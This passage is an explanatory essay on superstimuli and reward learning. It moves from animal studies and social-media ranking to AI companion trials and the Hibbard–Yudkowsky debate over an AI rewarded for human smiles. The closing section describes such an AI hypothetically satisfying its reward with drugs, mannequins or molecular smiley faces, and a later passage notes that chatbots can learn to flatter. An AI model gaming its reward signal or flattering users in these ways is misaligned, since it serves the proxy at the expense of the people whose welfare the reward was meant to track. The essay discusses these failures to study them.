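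### Rats that chase the signal

In another standard experiment, a lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds, and then a food pellet drops into a cup nearby. The rat gets the pellet whatever it does. After enough repetitions, some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the cup when the lever appears and wait there. Others, called sign-trackers, run to the lever and sniff or gnaw it.

*Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that pigeons do this too. Herbert Jenkins and Bruce Moore reported in 1973 that pigeons pecked at a lit disc as if eating it when the light predicted grain, and as if drinking it when the light predicted water. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* argues against the apparent explanation, that the signal has simply taken the place of the food, because an animal's response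 also depends on the kind of signal and on the animal's bodily state. When William Timberlake and Douglas Grant used a live rat as the signal for food, other rats approached it and sniffed it sociably instead of trying to eat it.

An animal can lose food by pursuing the signal for it. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams ran an experiment in which pecking the lit disc cancelled the grain that would otherwise have followed. Their pigeons still pecked on many trials, and got no grain on those trials.

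In 2011 Shelly Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in both kinds of rat while the rats learned about the lever. In sign-trackers, the burst of dopamine moved from the pellet to the lever, as the standard theory of temporal-difference errors predicts. In goal-trackers, according to *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, the dopamine response to the food persisted even though the rats had learned that the lever predicted it. A drug that blocks dopamine prevented sign-trackers from learning their response, but goal-trackers still learned theirs.

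In *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, blocking D1 dopamine receptors impaired the learning of both sign-tracking and approach to the place where food arrived, while blocking D2 receptors impaired only the learning of sign-tracking. The D1 result suggests that *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* may be too simple in concluding that dopamine makes a signal attractive but is not needed to learn what the signal predicts.

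Sign-trackers seem to find the lever rewarding in itself. Terry Robinson and Flagel found in 2009 that sign-trackers would poke their noses into a hole just to make the lever appear briefly, and did so more than goal-trackers. We lack similar evidence that gull chicks would work to see a red rod. Some studies have also found that sign-trackers keep approaching the lever after the food has lost its value, though other researchers dispute this.

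The two groups received the same pellets after the same signal but came to pursue different things. Flagel's main comparison used rats from two lines bred for how they respond to new surroundings, so inborn differences in the reward system could explain part of the result. But ordinary laboratory rats also divide into sign-trackers and goal-trackers, and nobody could have predicted which rats would track the sign and which the goal from a list of what triggers reward in rats.

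### When a disgusting signal becomes attractive

In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge trained rats with a lever whose appearance was always followed by a squirt of water, about as salty as the Dead Sea, into their mouths. The rats soon learned to back away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that depleted their bodies of sodium, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, before tasting the salty water again, the rats ran up to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

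Robinson and Berridge's rats changed their response to the lever without any new taste of the salty water, which is faster than ordinary value learning allows. Suppose the lever's stored value is −5, the salty water is now worth +5 to a rat short of sodium, and α = 0.1. One new taste would raise the stored value only to −4, and it would take seven to bring it above zero.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes that the brain recalculates a signal's attraction from the body's current state each time the signal appears. This recalculation must be able to change the sign of the signal's value. Multiplying the lever's value of −5 by some measure of need would only make the lever more or less repulsive, whereas adding an amount that grows with the need could make it attractive.

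*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that learned signals depend on bodily need in the same way as food and water do. Salt is an unusually clear example. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that rats also change how much they work for salt when they need it, even if they have never lacked it before. Hunger works differently in at least some experiments. In 1992 Balleine found that rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, unless they had previously eaten that food while full. Perhaps a special link between needing sodium and seeking it evolved because an animal that first runs short of sodium may have no time to learn.

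Taste still matters. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* reports that disrupting either the taste of sodium or the body's signal of need impairs the appetite for it. Whether saltiness is rewarding therefore depends on what the body lacks, so the drive is more than a fixed liking for a taste. It was still odd that the rats gnawed a metal lever with no salt on it. They ran to that lever because of earlier learning, and the depletion changed how attractive it was.

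### Avoiding a drug you would enjoy

The same separation between reward and what people pursue is central to Byrnes's model of the brain, in which a mostly hardwired part issues rewards and a much larger part learns. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he distinguishes between learning how the world works and learning what feels good or bad to think about, both of which happen in the larger part. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda has a new belief but the same desires, whereas someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again.

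A person deciding what to do can rely only on these learned feelings, because the hardwired part can't reward an experience that hasn't happened. Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. If he smoked, the nicotine would presumably trigger reward, and he would start to want cigarettes. Because he has never smoked, that learning hasn't happened, and the idea of smoking still seems bad to him. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration.

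Some people go further and act on what they want now to change what they will find rewarding later. For example, some people with alcoholism take disulfiram because it makes drinking alcohol unpleasant.

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls connects reward and motivation more closely. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out his theory that each reward that genes specify is itself a goal for action. One specification then explains both why an animal works for food and why it enjoys eating it. Evolution has to produce both effects, and one specification is simpler than two.

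Avoiding cigarettes is consistent with Rolls's theory, because a non-smoker could be weighing the enjoyment of smoking against other rewards, such as good health and their family's approval. Byrnes would agree that such rewards helped form the person's dislike of smoking, but the two accounts differ on what happens at the moment of choice. On Byrnes's account, the enjoyment of a first cigarette doesn't motivate someone, even if they fully expect to enjoy it, unless something they have already learned makes that enjoyment attractive. People who are merely curious about a drug show that an expected pleasure can sometimes be attractive enough to motivate them.

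### Can genes point at an idea?

Many human desires concern things that no simple detector could recognise, such as a friend's reputation or a fair division of property. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot specify these desires directly. His argument starts from artificial neural networks. Before a network is trained, nobody can write code that will find its concept of a tree, because nobody knows which parts will come to represent trees.

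Turner, like Byrnes in his argument about mice, thinks that genes cannot specify which neurons will represent a learned concept. Evolution could not have wired fear to the neurons that would later represent a child's concept of death, and Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of cheating on a partner or of someone else's higher status. Genes can, however, specify a circuit that uses signals from the eye, because those signals always arrive in the same place, so a detector for cute faces would be possible.

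Perhaps concepts form in predictable places in the brain, with "person" always a certain distance from "face". Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised quite differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place for "person" would fail in them, yet they still care about others. He put the chance that genes gain access to several interesting kinds of thought at 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and then lowered it to 3. He lowered it partly because of an old argument over whether pecking in chicks is innate. Konrad Lorenz thought it was, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to evidence that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg.

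A reviewer of Turner's essay objected that elaborate systems for regulating the body evolved long before the cortex. The reviewer argued that the cortex learns to predict signals from the body, so a thought about a dangerous man with a weapon becomes linked to older fear circuits. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this process gives genes access to abstract ideas.

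Byrnes's Thought Assessors, the learned predictors that can set off innate reactions, offer a way for this to happen without genes having to locate anything. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he uses the example of spiders:

1. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to something that skitters, and the person becomes jittery.
2. The same reaction forces the person's attention onto the spider and away from, say, a daydream about Taylor Swift.
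3. Once attention has shifted, a learned predictor records the person's new thoughts, such as the shape and movement of the spider.
4. When similar thoughts recur, the predictor can set off the reaction by itself.

Someone told that a spider is behind them can therefore feel jittery without seeing it. The genes specify a detector and where the predictor sends its output, and the person learns the concept from experience. Byrnes accepts most of Turner's premise and mainly replies that genes can still influence a lot indirectly. He is confident about the detectors and predictors, but calls his specific proposals about compassion and status new and speculative.

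Imprinting shows how this could work in a simpler case. A newly hatched gosling tends to follow the first large moving thing it sees. It soon learns what that thing looks like, and from then on it follows that individual rather than anything that moves. Movement triggers the learning, but the gosling becomes attached to its mother, or to Lorenz himself in some of his experiments.

### Fitting desires to the reward too little or too much

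Learning can continue after this. In the cola example, the value of friends fell back to 0 as experience became more varied, because their company had never triggered the reward. Byrnes thinks this is a general tendency and calls the process behind it sculpting. The longer a learner's desires adjust to its reward function, the more closely they match it, including its mistakes. A person whose desires matched their reward function perfectly would want every drug and every fake that triggered it.

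Stopping the adjustment early has drawbacks too. The learner keeps whatever desires it had at that point, which depend on the order of its experiences. Its concepts may also fail to cover new cases. Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to be helpful and could persuade an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith, which would be helpful in some senses of the word but not in others. A person facing this choice can keep checking how they feel about it, but a learner cut off from its reward function has no further source of guidance.

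The essay is about designing AI, and it uses the distinction to relate two kinds of failure. A misspecified reward does harm when desires keep adjusting to it, while a misgeneralised goal does harm when desires do not adjust enough. Byrnes doubts that a designer could avoid both by stopping the adjustment at the right moment, because the intended desire may not form first. For example, a child who gets into trouble for misleading people could learn not to mislead them or not to get caught. Byrnes expects the child to learn the second lesson sooner, because the child directly experiences other people's annoyance.

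Human compassion seems to depend both on learning and on protection from further learning. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being that offers him a bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that will vaporise a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. He thinks this is because a learned model of other people updates only when a person is physically present. The model still produces sympathy when he thinks about absent people, but it does not learn from their absence that their suffering is harmless. If it did, most of us would gradually learn to betray our friends when they weren't there.

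The same arrangement can preserve a mistake. Someone with a spider phobia becomes frightened at the thought of a spider, and that fright seems to reinforce the phobia, so seeing thousands of harmless garden spiders may not reduce it.

A commenter on the essay doubts that compassion is as innate as this suggests. For most of history, people who lived alongside slaves saw them suffer every day and had no objection to slavery. They should have objected if being around suffering people were enough to teach compassion. The commenter thinks people absorb much of their morality from culture and reasoning until it feels natural. Both explanations could be partly right, and both imply that people can come to care about things no innate detector responds to.

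### What people refuse

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked his readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. While connected, you would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would really be floating in a tank with electrodes in your brain. Nozick thought most people would refuse to connect for life, because they want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

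The experience machine is the most thorough superstimulus anyone could build, because it would supply every cue and, if necessary, the reward as well. Someone who wanted only cues or reward should agree at once to enter it. A person who refuses is judging the plan by what would happen in the world. They may object, for example, that the novel they seemed to write inside the machine would not exist, even though they would never notice the difference.

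Unearned admiration is a related case. Byrnes considers a mathematician who hopes to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. He thinks this wish grows out of innate rewards for satisfying curiosity and for being admired. Yet some mathematicians would refuse a proof that someone secretly offered them to pass off as their own, even though the admiration would be real.

This refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mathematician who cared only about reward might also refuse. According to Byrnes, social rewards depend on what a person is thinking, so the thought "I am a fraud" could spoil the reward whenever someone congratulated the mathematician. Nozick's machine avoids this problem because people forget that they are connected. The thought of living in a tank might be unpleasant for the few minutes it takes to decide, but someone who wanted as much reward as possible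 would accept those minutes to get a lifetime of bliss.

Surveys have complicated Nozick's prediction. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that they were already connected to the machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay, and half still chose to stay when it was the life of a rich artist in Monaco. If people cared most about contact with reality, far more of them should have left for Monaco. De Brigard suggested that people mainly prefer the life they are used to.

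Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84 per cent of the students he asked a version of Nozick's original question refused to connect. Many gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as the risk that the machine would break down. When he asked them to choose for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in such a machine, a small majority favoured the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter the machine, and far more willing to take one that improved their abilities. More people accepted the offers that cut them off less from the world.

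Preference for the status quo and mistrust of the experience machine explain some refusals, but probably not all of them. The survey answers are also weak evidence of what people would do. Some people who say they would refuse the machine spend evenings playing slot machines. People give up nothing by refusing a machine that doesn't exist, and they may earn some approval by saying that they value reality.

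The cigarette example illustrates another difficulty. People who refuse the machine have never been inside one, so their desires have had no chance to adjust to it. Their answers are evidence of what they want now, but very weak evidence of what they would want after a week inside it.

Animals and people can learn to pursue direct stimulation of the brain at the expense of other needs. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain regions of their own brains. Later experimenters found that some rats chose stimulation over food until they were close to starving. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain. The electrode also produced erotic sensations, and at her worst she used it all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. More than once she asked her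 relatives to keep the control box from her, then demanded it back.

Her requests suggest that she still wanted a life without the box, even though she had also come to want the stimulation, as her demands suggest. Her case fits Byrnes's account, in which experiencing a reward can create a desire that the person would earlier have rejected, though one patient can't show how most people would respond.

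### From a trigger to a target

Split tests with saccharin and sexual pictures show that sweetness and a partner's appearance can trigger reward on their own. To predict what credit assignment will reinforce, a researcher would still need to know what the learner was representing when the reward arrived and how varied its experience has been since. Later signals can also change what an animal learns, as glucose in the gut does for mice.

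If a superstimulus triggers more reward than the real thing, a learner that tries both, and whose desires keep adjusting, is more likely to end up preferring the superstimulus. But the learner may never try it, or something may stop its desires from adjusting. People who have never smoked, for example, do not crave cigarettes, even though their nicotine receptors are much the same as smokers' were before their first cigarette.

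## Engagement-ranked media: when an algorithm searches for the cue

Social media makes it harder to avoid trying a superstimulus because ranking software chooses what each user sees, records how the user responds and uses that record to choose what to show next.

Most of the superstimuli described so far were fixed. A brewery's bottle design didn't change when beetles mounted the bottles. Baerends and Drent adjusted their dummy eggs after each choice a gull made, but only to measure its preferences. Cuckoos' begging calls can improve through selection, but that takes many generations. A ranking system can adjust to each person within hours, and it keeps adjusting for as long as the person uses the platform.

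In Staddon's explanation of the giant egg, a response can keep rising outside the range of stimuli that selection tested. A search that favours whatever gets the larger response will therefore tend to move beyond that range, if it can find stimuli there.

### How a ranking system works

Platforms differ in their details, but a typical system repeats the same few steps:

1. The software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
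2. A trained model predicts how the user would respond to each post, such as the chance of a click or a like, or how long the user would watch.
3. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results to give the post a score.
4. It shows the user the posts with the highest scores and records what the user does.
5. The new records become training data for the model.

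*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes. In the weights Twitter published that month, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

Suppose a platform gives a weight of 1 to a like, 10 to a comment and 1 to each minute of viewing (these numbers are invented). It has to choose between showing a user a friend's holiday photos and a video of two strangers shouting in a car park.

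| | Friend's photos | Shouting strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Expected viewing time in minutes | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Score | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.45 |
| User's own rating out of 10, if asked | 8 | 3 |

The shouting strangers score much higher than the photos, although the user values the photos more. This could happen even if the predictions were perfectly accurate, because the score doesn't include the user's rating. A weight above 4 on likes would reverse the order, but it would also favour any other post that people like without much thought.

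If the user comments on the video, the model will predict more comments on similar videos, and a video of a louder argument may rank first tomorrow. People who make videos can also see which ones do well and make more like them, so the search extends to videos that don't exist yet.

Companies can change what their software searches for. Facebook began counting an angry reaction as five likes in 2017 and had cut its weight to zero by late 2020.

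### Which cues the search finds

If posts with some feature get more responses, a ranking model will learn to predict more responses to posts with that feature, whether people respond because of an innate detector, a learned interest or a recent fashion. The model can learn this without a theory of human instincts.

Faces are a likely candidate for an innate cue. Deaner's macaques gave up juice to see certain faces, and Saeideh Bakhshi and colleagues reported in 2014 that Instagram photos with faces were 38 per cent more likely to receive likes than photos without. But a photo of a friend's face also contains news about the friend, so we can't use the Instagram figure to separate the appeal of faces from the appeal of friends.

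A platform can supply novelty more easily than almost anyone else, because its feed never has to show the same thing twice. In 2018, Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues found that false news on Twitter was more novel than true news and spread further and faster. They suggested that novelty helped it spread, though they could not rule out other explanations with their data.

The evidence that signs of threat attract clicks is mixed. The news site Upworthy used to randomly show readers different headlines for the same story and keep the one that got the most clicks. Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed these tests in 2023 and found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent. But words expressing fear slightly lowered it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers click on any sign of danger.

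Like counts differ from these cues in that the person who posted responds to them, not the reader. A count seems to work as a sign of approval, which people have probably cared about for as long as they have lived in groups.

### Likes and the timing of posts

If likes are rewarding, people should post again sooner when they have been getting more of them. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested this with 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

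The researchers adapted a theory of how fast rats press a lever for food. A rat that presses quickly tires itself out, while one that presses slowly misses food it could have had. In a simple version, waiting a time τ between actions has a total cost of

C/τ + R̄τ

where

- C sets how much effort it takes to act in quick succession;
- R̄ is the average reward per unit of time, and therefore what the animal gives up by waiting.

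The cost is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄). If C = 16 and R̄ = 1 per day, the best wait is four days. If the reward rate rises to 4 per day, the best wait falls to two days.

In Lindström and colleagues' model, each user gradually finds a good waiting time between posts by trial and error. The model fitted the behaviour of about 70 per cent of the Instagram users better than a model without learning did. Instagram users waited about 18 per cent less, or eight hours less, between posts when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the wait was 8 to 18 per cent shorter. A 1 per cent rise in the reward rate went with a wait about 0.34 per cent shorter on Instagram, compared with about 0.5 per cent in the simple formula.

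Something else, such as an exciting month, could have produced both more likes and more posts in these data, so the researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

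The effect is real but modest, and reward learning is only part of the explanation. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 2,696 Twitter users and found that a model combining reward learning with habit fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model. The habit component repeats the user's recent posting pace regardless of likes. It had more influence on people who posted often, much as Adams's well-practised rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. The most frequent posters may therefore respond to likes less than other people do, even though they look the most hooked on them.

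### What a like can show about the drive

Researchers can supply sweetness without calories, but a like is harder to separate from the approval it signals, because tapping the button is itself a small act of approval. Someone who posts more after a run of likes might want a high number on the screen, the good opinion of particular people, a bigger audience or the income that an audience brings. All of these motives predict the same change in posting. Lindström and colleagues chose the forums partly because users there are less likely to be posting for money, but the other possibilities remain.

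Their experiment comes closer to a split test. The likes on the memes seemed to come from other participants, but the researchers drew the numbers at random. The cue therefore changed behaviour without the approval it normally signals. However, the participants presumably thought the likes were genuine, so a desire for real approval would have produced the same result.

A sharper test would tell half the participants that software generates the likes. If they still posted faster when they got more likes, the number itself would be somewhat rewarding. If the effect disappeared, they must have wanted approval from a person.

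### Does engagement match what people say they want?

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with its users' judgements. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

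The tweets chosen by the ranking system expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Users valued the system's choices slightly more overall (by 0.06), but for political tweets they valued its choices less (by 0.18).

For most subjects, a prediction of what someone would click on was a passable guide to what they wanted to see, so the audit doesn't support the claim that ranking by engagement gives people what they dislike. Political tweets were the exception, and anger was by far the most strongly amplified emotion in them. The audit compared the system's choices with other tweets from accounts the user follows, which helps to rule out the possibility that people see angry tweets only because they follow angry accounts.

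In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied self-control in about 2,000 American adults, using their behavior rather than their opinions of individual posts. For about three weeks, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their daily use of six kinds of app, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped. If people had only been responding to the payments, their use should have returned to normal at once. The lasting reduction suggests that using the apps creates a habit.

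Other participants received an app that let them set daily limits on their own future use. Nobody paid them to set limits, but they cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. A person without self-control problems would have no reason to set such a limit. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to both results and estimate that self-control problems account for about a third of social media use.

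A person can also use a platform willingly while wishing it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this in more than 1,000 American college students, using financial incentives to encourage honest answers. According to a Brookings summary (2026), TikTok users would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access, or $39 if fewer people on their campus used it. But they would also pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, including themselves, for four weeks. When the researchers asked why people used a product they would rather see disappear, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

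This result can occur without a superstimulus, or even a lapse of self-control. A student can judge that having TikTok is better than being the only person without it, but that a campus without TikTok would be better still. Her hours on the app would then exaggerate how much good it does her, even if she never scrolled longer than she intended.

### Are stated preferences any better?

When researchers ask people which tweets they want to see, people may describe the reader they would like to be. They give up nothing by saying they want fewer angry tweets, and answering questions about 20 tweets in a row is not much like scrolling on a bus. Someone might also call celebrity gossip a waste of time and yet be no worse off for reading it.

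The limits that Allcott and colleagues' participants set are less open to this objection than survey answers, because the limits kept people from using something they would otherwise have used. The responses of Bursztyn and colleagues' students are also less open to it, because the students had money at stake. Even so, a limit that someone sets in the morning may reflect an ideal as much as a considered judgement, and it is not obvious that it should always override their later wish for another ten minutes.

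People's considered preferences are not always more generous to their opponents than their clicks are. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets shown to each user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets by the user's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement system, so a larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from opponents.

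### A user of two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that even a company that cares only about its users' welfare could go wrong by maximising engagement. They compare the company to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping somebody would take them away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be safe.

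Their model divides the user into an impulsive part and a forward-looking part, and treats the forward-looking part's preferences as the user's real ones. Each post hooks the impulsive part with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next post without deciding to. Otherwise the forward-looking part chooses whether to stay. After each post, the forward-looking part still wants more with probability q, and once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it.

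The forward-looking part wants an average of 1/(1 − q) posts. Once it has had enough, the user still sees an average of p/(1 − p) more before a post fails to hook the impulsive part. If each wanted post is worth v and the time spent on any post would have been worth W elsewhere, the expected net value of a visit is

v/(1 − q) − W[1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)]

The sum in square brackets is the average length of the visit, which is what the platform can observe. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

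| Version of the platform | q | p | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Length of visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| More worthwhile | 0.95 | 0.50 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 39 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| More tempting still | 0.90 | 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 0.90 | 0.96 | 10 | 24 | 34 | −4 |

Making the platform more worthwhile nearly doubles the length of a visit and doubles the user's benefit. Making it more tempting lengthens visits about as much but almost halves the benefit. A company that looked only at visit length could not tell which change it had made. In the last row, a visit would do the user more harm than good, so the forward-looking part of the user stops opening the app. The company would see engagement rise with every change until the user suddenly quit.

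The impulsive part of this user resembles a gull chick pecking at a rod, because a post can trigger the next swipe without being rewarding. However, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that only the forward-looking part's preferences count, and their model gives no reason to reject the view that impulsive pleasures count too.

### AI companions and simulated attention

A ranking system can only choose from existing posts, but a chatbot writes a new reply for each user, so a company could in principle search a far larger range of responses for the ones that keep people talking. Chatbots can also learn to flatter. An AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, supplies many cues of attention even though nobody is listening. It answers at once, remembers what you told it and never seems bored.

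AI companions seem to help in the short term. In the experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that they found benefits over a day and over a week.

Longer trials have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-term university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9 per cent in students who texted a peer and by about 2 per cent in those who used the chatbot or kept a journal.

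The chatbot relieved loneliness less than a stranger who might be busy, awkward or dull, which suggests that relieving loneliness takes more than warm words. But the students knew whether they were talking to a chatbot or a fellow student, and a fellow student could also become a friend on campus. We therefore cannot tell from the trial whether the chatbot's messages lacked something or whether knowing their source spoiled the effect.

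In 2024, Yidan Yin and colleagues separated the effect of a message from the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote it. People felt more heard after reading replies written by an AI than after reading replies written by a person, but they felt less heard when the researchers told them that a reply came from an AI. So the words can work as a cue without a listener, but believing that there is a listener adds to the effect. Belief made a similar difference to people's arousal at sexual images.

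Some trials have found no effect from companion chatbots. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), talking with a companion for 21 days made no overall difference to people's social health or relationships. The comparison group played word games, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the games were more habit-forming than the companion at a follow-up four weeks later. This is evidence against the assumption that simulated affection must be unusually hard to give up.

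In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants, and that the AI group found the conversations pleasant but ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

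This is close to what a superstimulus account would predict, with pleasant conversations replacing more useful ones. But the researchers told people to have these conversations, including people who would never have chosen to. A daily instruction to discuss your personal life could also make you dwell on your problems. Fréget himself told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may prolong rumination. A comparison group that wrote in a private diary every day would help show how much of the harm came from the AI.

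Studies of people who chose companions for themselves have a different weakness, which is that they can't easily separate cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The researchers measured all three at the same survey, so loneliness may have driven people to the chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and, according to Hedrih (2026), found signs of influence in both directions. About a quarter of the people whom Zhang and colleagues reached again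 had stopped using Character.AI, so its appeal fades for some.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided the problem of telling reluctant people to use AI by taking it away from people who already did. They blocked AI assistants on the browsers of 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Among the 442 who answered a survey two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations. Their general mood did not improve. All the participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it heavily may have been less likely to take part.

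About 84 per cent of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the block they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. An AI can therefore reduce human contact without imitating affection, by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked each other.

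## The argument about an AI rewarded for smiles or approval

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in the journal *Computer Graphics* building machines that would find human happiness rewarding. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the trained recogniser into a much more intelligent machine as its source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. The intelligent machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat those predictions as rewards.

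In this design, a smile is a cue that tracks happiness. Hibbard hoped the machine would feel unconditional love for all humans. Yudkowsky thought the plan would destroy the world if anyone managed to carry it out. They argued about it on mailing lists between 2003 and 2006.

### Mannequins and smiley faces

In May 2003 Yudkowsky wrote that either a euphoria drug or quintillions of microscopic mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's machine. The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins.

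In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent mind learns a model of the world rather than just chasing an immediate stimulus. This model would connect happiness with family life, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother starts with simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles and grows much richer as the baby learns. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

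Research on learning in animals and people gives Hibbard some support. A learner can come to value things that were present when a reward arrived, so a machine rewarded for smiles might come to care about the people who smile, or about something quite different. Hibbard's love for his wife probably depends on other innate social rewards, which his machine would lack. An accurate model of the world would also include the fact that drugs and dolls can produce the right signals. Better knowledge makes such fakes easier to find, but the machine's goals determine whether it uses them.

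In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used Hibbard's plan as an example of how AI could go wrong. The published version appeared in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In the chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with the reward Hibbard proposed would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser that is more accurate than any human and would not be fooled by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they describe a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a human one.

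### Telling two things apart and sorting them

In his second reply, *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human face. Any computer can do that, because the images contain different pixels. But he doubted that the machine would classify them as Hibbard wanted, with the human face counting as a smile and the smiley face not, because the images themselves don't specify which one should count.

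Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, labelled "yes", and some frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled "no". The rules "a smile on a human face" and "anything shaped like a smile" both label every example correctly. They give different answers only for a molecular smiley face, which the machine doesn't encounter until training is over. Split tests are necessary in animals for the same reason.

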